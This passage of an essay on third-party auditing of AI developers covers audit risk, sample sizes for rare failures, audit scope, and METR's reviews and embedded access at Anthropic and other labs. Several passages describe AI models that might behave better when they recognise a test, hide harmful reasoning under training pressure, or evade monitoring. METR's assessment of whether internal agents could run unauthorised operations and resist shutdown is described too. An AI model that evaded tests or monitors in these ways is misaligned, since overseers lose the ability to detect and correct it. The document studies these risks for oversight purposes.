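| Only 12 sessions involved misfiled records | Two more would break the limit | Moderate, because the search compared only names and addresses | The limit on the access branch |
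| Staff repaired each fault within 10,000 sessions | Taking twice as long could add ten leaks | Moderate, because the log may record when staff closed the ticket | The limit on the repair branch |
| The database refuses requests for other customers' records | One fault could expose thousands of people | Low, because the auditor has inspected the settings | Most of the access branch |

The auditor should start with the completeness of the list, which ranks high on all three. A database failure would be worse than a few misfiled records, but little doubt remains about the database, so a quick check that nobody has changed its settings may be enough. Dallas would also sample some less important areas, because otherwise a developer that knew how auditors rank claims could neglect everything near the bottom.

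### Evidence that could change the conclusion

For each claim near the top, the auditor looks for evidence that would probably be different if the claim were false. For example, someone can read the assistant's standing instructions in an hour and will see whether they contain a real customer's complaint. A random sample of 300 sessions would take much longer to read and would probably miss the problem unless the assistant quoted the complaint in about one session in 100.

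Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to compare tests in this way. A *red team* is a group of testers who attack a system with its owner's consent. Suppose that one red team's campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of systems that are too risky and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the auditor can multiply the odds that the system is too risky by:

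(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

A fixed set of prompts might draw a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries from a risky system and once in 2,000 from an acceptable one. Testers would then need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply to change the odds that the system is risky as much as that one campaign did.

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the method, and nobody has measured them for a real red team. They still show why a high success rate is a poor reason to hire a red team. If a team breaks into safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure to break into a particular system is not evidence that the system is safe or unsafe.

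The auditor then has to pick records from a source that would contain the failure. An accountant can't find unrecorded debts by checking the recorded ones, so the PCAOB suggests looking at later payments, which may reveal bills the company left out. For the same reason, the shop's auditor can't find unreported leaks by sampling the incident log. Customers' complaints and copies of emails on the mail server are better places to look.

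Some records are too important to sample. The shop had only two faults in three months, so the auditor should examine both. The auditor should choose which of the other records to check, since the shop could otherwise offer its best ones. Under PCAOB rules, auditors testing a company's controls ordinarily count a missing record from their selection as a failure of the control. Zhao left open who should bear the uncertainty when a log is lost, and under this rule the company does.

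### The audit risk model

Auditors also need to decide how hard to look. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines *audit risk* as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when a company's accounts contain a material error. It depends on three other risks:

- *Inherent risk* is how prone a claim is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls.
- *Control risk* is the risk that those controls will fail to prevent such an error or to catch it in time.
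- *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

Auditors often write the relationship as a multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor can influence only the last of these, by doing more or better work. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent and estimates inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent:

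detection risk = 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

The procedures can miss a material error no more than 12.5 per cent of the time. If the company's controls were useless, control risk would be 100 per cent and the limit would fall to 6.25 per cent. The auditor would have to do more work to reach the same audit risk.

The chance that a favourable report is wrong is higher than 5 per cent. In 100 such audits, 40 sets of claims would contain a material error that had got past the company's controls. The auditor would catch 35 of these errors and miss five. If the auditor never raised a false alarm, 65 reports would be favourable, and five of those, or about 7.7 per cent, would be wrong.

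The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete mathematical formula, and its inputs are particularly hard to estimate for AI. Financial auditors can draw on long experience of where errors occur, but third-party audits of AI developers have only just begun. A developer may also replace an AI model before anyone has learned how often its controls fail.

Inherent risk and control risk may rise together as well. A more capable model can do more damage, and it may also be better at evading the software that monitors it. Suppose the auditor took the 80 and 50 per cent from experience with an older model, and the true figures for the new one are 90 and 80 per cent. With the same procedures, audit risk is:

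0.9 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.09

This is nearly twice the target, and the auditor's own work would not reveal it. Detection risk is uncertain too, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Doing Audits Right* (2025), which concerns audits of online platforms, adds that detection risk can rise when auditors lack data they need. Reading more of the available records doesn't solve either problem.

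The model can still help with planning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. It requires auditors to analyse inherent, control and detection risk for each legal obligation before they design their methods. Auditors of AI systems could do the same for each claim, using ratings such as "high" and "low" when they lack reliable percentages. They could then examine a claim more closely if its inherent and control risks are both high.

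### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of all records contain a failure. The chance that one randomly chosen record is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that *n* independently chosen records are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of missing such a failure rate needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample, which the auditor rounds up to a whole number:

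n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Records needed, all of them clean |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives a common shortcut, the "rule of three", from the same formula. The auditor divides three by the failure rate to estimate how many clean records are needed to rule it out. The size of the whole collection hardly matters unless it is very small. An auditor needs 59 clean records to rule out a 5 per cent failure rate whether the company has 10,000 records or ten million.

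The result means that if the failure rate were 5 per cent or more, a sample of 59 records would contain no failures at most one time in 20. As *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out, the bound gives neither a probability for the true rate nor a prediction that no errors will occur. The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance, because checking records until the figures look good requires a different calculation.

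Finding even one failure considerably raises the failure rate an auditor must allow for. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an accountants' guide, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 records can conclude that the rate is no higher than 4.9 per cent. One failure raises that limit to 7.7 per cent, and two raise it to 10.2 per cent. An auditor who expects to find one failure should plan to check between 90 and 100 records to keep the limit below 5 per cent.

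The shop claims a leak rate below one in 100,000, so its auditor would need a clean sample of about 300,000 sessions, a tenth of the total. At two minutes a session, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working for a year. The sample would also be likely to fail even if the claim were true. If 28 sessions really leaked, each would have a 90 per cent chance of falling outside the sample, and the chance that all 28 did is:

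0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05

The auditor would therefore find at least one leak about 95 per cent of the time and could not confirm the claim, even though it is true. Requiring a sample with no failures suits a system that performs much better than its claim requires, but the shop meets its claim by only one session.

Sampling something less rare would be better. Software can search all 3 million sessions for details of other customers, and the auditor then needs to know what share of leaks the software misses. To find out, the auditor could plant 299 made-up leaks in copies of old sessions. If the software finds all of them, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of leaks of that kind. The result depends on how closely the planted leaks resemble real ones. If they all contain full names and addresses, the test doesn't measure whether the software detects hints.

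### Failures that random samples miss

Public safety tests are often too small to detect rare failures. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries, the test would find no harmful replies about 59 per cent of the time. Kaur calculates that such tests are adequate for harms that occur in about 1 per cent of replies, but that even 100,000 prompts can be too few for the rarest harms. If a model gave no harmful replies to 100,000 prompts, the odds that it fails once in 100,000 tries rather than once in 200,000 would fall by less than half.

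These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise a failure when they see one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) more cautiously assumes that reviewers can be relied on to notice an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times in the sample. To have a 95 per cent chance of including ten examples, a sample must contain about 16 on average, instead of the three needed for the same chance of including at least one. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, that means about 1.6 million sessions.

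Related failures make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose testers write 30 questions and have software reword each one ten ways. If all ten versions of a question tend to pass or fail together, the 300 prompts give about as much information as 30. If there are no failures, the test then rules out only failure rates above about 10 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent prompts would allow. Testing a system's components separately doesn't necessarily help. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that, for systems that fail only when every component fails, this has no advantage over testing the whole system if the components' failures may depend on each other in any way.

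Failures can also cluster in time. By the shop's figures, up to ten of its leaks occurred during the two faults, which together spanned 20,000 sessions. A sample from those periods would contain about 50 times as many leaks as a random sample of the same size from the whole three months.

Deliberate failures are even harder to detect. An employee who deletes an embarrassing record removes it from the collection that the auditor samples, so the auditor can't find it by taking a larger sample. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately, so a weakness that affects one ordinary prompt in a million may affect every prompt from an attacker who has found it. Kaur argues that if a model follows one strategy whenever it recognises a test, that strategy limits the total that any combination of tests can reveal.

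Targeted testing is better in all these situations. One form is "deep thin slice" sampling, Dallas's term for examining a narrow subject in great detail. The shop's auditor might follow one fault from the first customer's complaint through the alarm, the repair and the replays to the number in the shop's case. Dallas thinks three or four samples are enough for most inspections. If time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples but examine each just as thoroughly.

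Four clean random records rule out only failure rates above about 53 per cent. But inspectors use these small samples to look for bad habits, which tend to affect many records. If staff fill in half of all repair tickets wrongly, four random tickets would include at least one that is wrong about 94 per cent of the time. When inspectors find a weakness, they check further samples for that weakness alone to see how widespread it is.

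A targeted sample can't show how common a failure is. If an auditor picks the 50 most suspicious sessions and finds leaks in five, it doesn't follow that a tenth of all sessions contain leaks. To estimate the rate, the auditor must give every session a chance of being picked. Auditors therefore need targeted tests to find failures and random samples to measure how often they happen.

### Who decides what the audit covers

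A developer knows best which systems it has, but it may prefer that an auditor look at only some of them. AI companies run research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. They also describe companies that protect their public service well but leave the computers that store their models exposed. A thief who copied a model from those computers could run it without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

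A law or standard can specify what an audit covers, so that the developer doesn't choose. The largest platforms in the European Union must have their compliance with every relevant obligation audited at least once a year, and they may not influence the auditor's methods. Reports are easier to compare because the law sets which obligations the audit covers. But the European Commission has auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance, so the platform still has some influence over how demanding the test is. An auditor who finds that a platform meets its benchmarks, but has reservations about them, gives a conclusion of "positive with comments".

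A fixed scope also leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply criteria set in advance but choose their own methods and widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. They argue that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. Dallas gives nuclear inspectors similar freedom to change their samples as they learn more, but warns them against unnecessary "mission creep" and advises them to record changes to the plan. A written reason for each change would also help expose an auditor who widened the scope to earn a larger fee.

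Internal audits offer a model for settling disputes about scope. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the head of audit proposes a plan based on the company's greatest risks and the board approves it. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure outsiders on their own. But the managers being audited shouldn't approve the plan for an external audit either.

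The three approaches work best together. The law can set a minimum scope, the developer can supply a complete list of its systems, and the auditor can add to the minimum after seeing the list. If the developer objects to an addition, a board or regulator could decide whether to include it.

### The price of a wider scope

A wide scope catches failures that occur between the parts of a system. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that focused on such connections and found 58. These audits examined how components work together, how a system fits its surroundings, and how several systems affect one another. The review can't show how many failures narrower audits missed, but an auditor who examines only the model can't find failures that occur between the model and the rest of the system.

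The main drawback of checking more claims is that the auditor can check each one less thoroughly. Suppose the auditor has time to read 300 records. If they all concern one claim and all are clean, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Spread over ten claims, that is 30 records each, enough to rule out only a rate of about 10 per cent. Each of the ten results also has its own 5 per cent chance of missing such a rate, so the auditor can be less confident that all ten are right. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* gives the correction. To be 95 per cent confident of ruling out a 10 per cent rate for all ten claims at once, the auditor needs 51 clean records for each instead of 29, or 510 in total.

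Widening the scope costs more in some directions than in others. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of company governance:

| What the auditor examines | Cost | Disruption to releases | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and abilities | High | High | Fast |
| Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Medium | Medium | More slowly |
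| Who makes decisions and who can stop a release | Low | Low | Slowest |
| All three together | Highest | Medium | Slowly |

These ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, suggest that an auditor who has already tested a model can often add a governance review for less than the cost of a second round of model tests.

As a compromise, Dallas recommends reviewing the highest-level claims and arguments broadly, then examining a few areas in depth. The shop's auditor might spend a day on the whole case and the rest of the week on the standing instructions and the misfiled records. This leaves most of the records unread. ONR accepts the same limitation when it inspects nuclear sites by sampling, because the operator remains responsible for controlling the risk. Likewise, the shop must keep looking for leaks even if the auditor finds no problems in the sample.

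Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor left out and the reason for each exclusion. If an auditor never examined a shop's mail server, for example, customers should be able to tell whether the auditor ran out of time or the shop refused access.

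## How far an audit can rely on the developer

A company under audit can refuse access to some of its records, and it supplies the ones the auditor does see. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their systems and employ most of the people who understand it. An auditor has to decide which of the developer's statements to accept, which to check, and how to tell readers which ones it checked.

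### Reviewing an argument or building a new one

An outsider can review the developer's existing argument for weak evidence, faulty steps and missing subclaims. Or the outsider can carry out an independent assessment, choosing the question, listing the dangers and deciding what evidence to ask for. A reviewer would start from the shop's list of ways its assistant could leak data, while an independent assessor would trace where customers' data goes before looking at that list.

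Reviewing the developer's argument takes less work than writing a new one, because the developer knows its own systems and has written the first draft. A written argument also lets others hold the developer to its reasons later. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk, partly because the model made clear errors on long tasks. Once a later model completes such tasks, anyone who has read that report can see that Anthropic needs a new reason.

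The drawback of reviewing a developer's argument is that the developer chooses the subject. After its 2025 review, METR thought that outsiders should also make their own assessments, which might consider different dangers. A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by another route supports it better than two readings of one argument. But the evidence has to be separate too, because an assessor who builds a new argument on the developer's incident log will repeat any mistake in the log.

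### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has done both kinds of work at Anthropic, starting with reviews. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, METR received the unredacted text, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from behavioural tests of the models, and written and spoken answers to its questions.

METR could not check some of Anthropic's statements directly, so after Anthropic had answered the list of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. If their accounts had differed from Anthropic's, that would have suggested that someone had misunderstood or misrepresented the facts. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it managed only one interview before publication, which is weak evidence for a long list of assumptions.

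A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. The question concerned the model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to leave out the harmful parts. Anthropic first said that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would still have relied on it. Reviewers working mainly from published documents, as DeepMind's did, would have had little chance of finding the problem.

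Anthropic redacted technical details about how it trained its models, filtered their data and measured the differences between them. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions reasonable and clearly marked. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much Anthropic had scaled up the training of Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared on these points. METR could not verify the scale-up estimates.

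Despite its doubts, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 23 issues, while the final version listed 12, some of them new. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have held up if the developer had tried to game the review.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect misaligned behaviour. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about, so they might have missed more.

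METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to approve a model before release would not have this evidence.

Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 3 March version, but METR recommends reading its review of the 11 February version, which it received first. In 2025, METR published only a review of the corrected report. The two 2026 reviews let readers compare the developer's arguments before and after outside criticism.

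The review of May 2026 was much harsher. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff about how they used the model, but the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small sample.

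METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could speed up research considerably, and so add to the danger, long before it automated research completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of them.

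Redaction was a smaller issue in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), since Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular cuts. But Anthropic's report summarised internal tests, monitoring and survey results that the public could not see. METR saw some of this material through other work with Anthropic and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review.

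### The August 2026 report and METR's own assessment

Anthropic stated in its next report, in August 2026, that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

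The public sentence could therefore be true but misleading. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine a speed-up of a third or a half, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether the figure was below two would have approved the claim.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

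The other document was an independent assessment by METR, which set out to measure how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined test scores for unreleased models, training records, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of this material. Anthropic declined a few requests it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not repeat the tests.

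Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

The public evidence is much less conclusive. METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests. In the main analysis, scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR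 thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

In informal polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

METR relied heavily on evidence that the public can't see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

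Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too. That is a serious reason, since publishing evidence of a danger could increase the danger. But readers then have to trust METR's summary instead of Anthropic's, and METR itself thought readers were relying on its judgement more than was ideal. A second assessor with the same access could reduce this reliance on METR without publishing anything secret.

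Anthropic soon changed its position. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, it said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in each of its reviews, but it criticised more and more of the support for that conclusion. The criticism is evidence that METR was willing to embarrass a company it worked with. Nobody yet knows what METR or the company would do if METR decided a model was too dangerous to keep in use.

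### Four companies and a silent exit

METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR examined whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and to keep running when people tried to stop them.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and told METR how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

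No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But any company could have left silently before approving the use of its information. If six companies had joined and two had left after unfavorable private reports, the published report would look the same as if only four had taken part. Its findings about those four would still be valid, but they would make the industry look safer than it was.

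A company's option to leave an assessment can influence the assessor even if no company uses it. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and some of its decisions, including how often it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stood by its conclusions. Some companies might have refused to join without the option to leave silently, but publishing the list of participants at the start would let readers see who had left.

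METR also tests companies' safeguards directly, which gives it evidence that the developer did not select. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* describes this work and a similar exercise at OpenAI in October. The companies still decided which systems the testers could attack, but the results did not depend on anyone's account of how well those systems worked.

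### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors might both report finding no serious problems, even if one spent a week with a public model and the other spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in 2026 to make such differences visible. The levels depend mainly on how much auditors have to take on trust and how much access they would need to rely less on trust.

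| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says about its systems and how it uses them | Limited access to particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, because the auditor checks important statements against other evidence | Deeper access to internal records and staff, across more of the organisation |
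| AAL-3 | Very little that the conclusion depends on | Extensive access, with independent ways to confirm what the company provides |
| AAL-4 | Nothing important, because the conclusion has to hold even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | Continuous access and verification, strong enough to support an international treaty |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as roughly the best existing practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. METR's November assessment went beyond AAL-1 in access to records and staff but covered only one subject, so it was not a full AAL-2 audit of Anthropic.

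Audits at the top two levels are not yet possible. An auditor at AAL-4 would have to rule out, for example, that the company was training an undeclared model. That would require accounting for all the company's large clusters of computer chips, using records the company could not alter. METR could not even confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up the training of one declared model. Nobody has yet developed a reliable way to check such figures without exposing trade secrets.

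Security is another obstacle, because an auditor with continuous access to several developers would be an attractive target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but companies are unlikely to give full access to auditors whose defences are weaker than their own.

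Few specialists understand how developers train frontier models, and fewer still know how to detect when a company is hiding something. An auditor could reach a high level of assurance on one narrow claim sooner than on a whole company. For example, the shop's auditor could install an independent mail gateway to check claims about emails without relying on the shop, while still trusting it about everything else.

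### What published reports leave out

Readers can place an audit on such a scale only if the report describes how the auditors worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined published evaluation reports and found that most left out crucial context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and access to the model.

If an audit report leaves out what access the testers had and for how long, readers can't tell how strong its evidence is. "We found no dangerous behaviour" is weak evidence if the testers used an ordinary chat window for two days, and stronger if they spent a month with the safeguards turned off and could read the model's reasoning.

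Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an audit card stating who the auditors are, what they examined, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. They also found that most regulations and frameworks give little guidance on reporting this information.

METR's recent reports already disclose much about the evidence reviewers used and the developer's control over the review. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was fairly lightweight. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions and did not cause them to change any conclusions. Readers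 can therefore give the review less weight than the November assessment, which had far more evidence behind it.

An audit card is a set of claims, and its authors may not recognise their own conflicts of interest. A card also can't describe an audit that was never published, because a company that used a veto like the one Anthropic held would have blocked the card along with the report.

### Assessors inside the company

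Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives outsiders deep access because it can't publish everything relevant to its decisions. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains. Those on the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. So far, only METR is on the top tier.

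METR's team still can't normally see some things, including customers' data, legal advice and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but generally tries to share the designs when the stakes justify it. The team also works separately from other METR staff, including those on other projects with Anthropic. This protects secrets, but fewer colleagues can check the team's reasoning.

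In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
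| METR's review, October 2025 | Anthropic's argument about sabotage | Anthropic reviewed the text in advance, on an informal understanding that it would only protect secrets |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal AI agents at four companies | Each company could leave silently or redact its own non-public information, but could not veto the report |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | One section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
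| METR's assessment, November 2026 | The speed of AI development at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team, from October 2026 | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | An agreed subject for each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

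Anthropic's terms for the embedded team are the most favourable to readers. Anthropic has to fit each redaction into a category fixed in advance, whereas OpenAI can redact "confidential information", which could cover most of what an assessor sees there. The heavy redactions in November came under the older terms. The new terms will be tested when the embedded team wants to publish something similar, because a company could still try to stretch a category such as model design to cover evidence about how it trains its models.

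OpenAI's use of four assessors has a different advantage. If the company falls out with one, three others are still examining it, and they may notice different things. But if each assessor sees only its own subject, all four may miss failures that arise between subjects.

Delays in publishing an audit report matter because developers replace their models often. If an assessor finds a problem and the developer postpones the report by two months, many users may run into the problem before they can read about it. A short delay to repair a security flaw is reasonable, but the audit agreement should set a maximum length.

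### Who pays, and who can end the audit

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, according to KSL. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do give it access to their models and *tokens*, the units in which they measure and sell model use, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A dissatisfied company therefore has no fee to withhold, but it can withdraw the access and tokens METR needs for its work.

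SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants.

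SE Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the criticism. Anthropic gave up its veto and requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions don't cover friendships. The field has so few experts that a strict ban on social ties might exclude everyone qualified, but assessors could at least disclose those ties and stay out of work that involves close friends.

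The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they are there by law. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, although doing so after a critical report would attract attention.

Somebody has to pay for audits on a larger scale. Publicly traded companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a steady income but also a reason to please the client. Funding from donors removes that incentive, but donors may lose interest or favour certain subjects, and they could hardly fund continuous audits of every large developer. Developers could instead pay a levy, with a public body choosing the auditor and setting the fee. This would prevent a company from shopping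 for a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one, but the levy would require a law.

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to accept the work before they know what standards the controls should meet, which accountants' own rules discourage. Unless the government also sets terms for access and publication, a company could meet the deadline by hiring a consultant who reads a single report and needs permission to discuss it, just as it could by hiring a team that works in its offices and publishes freely.
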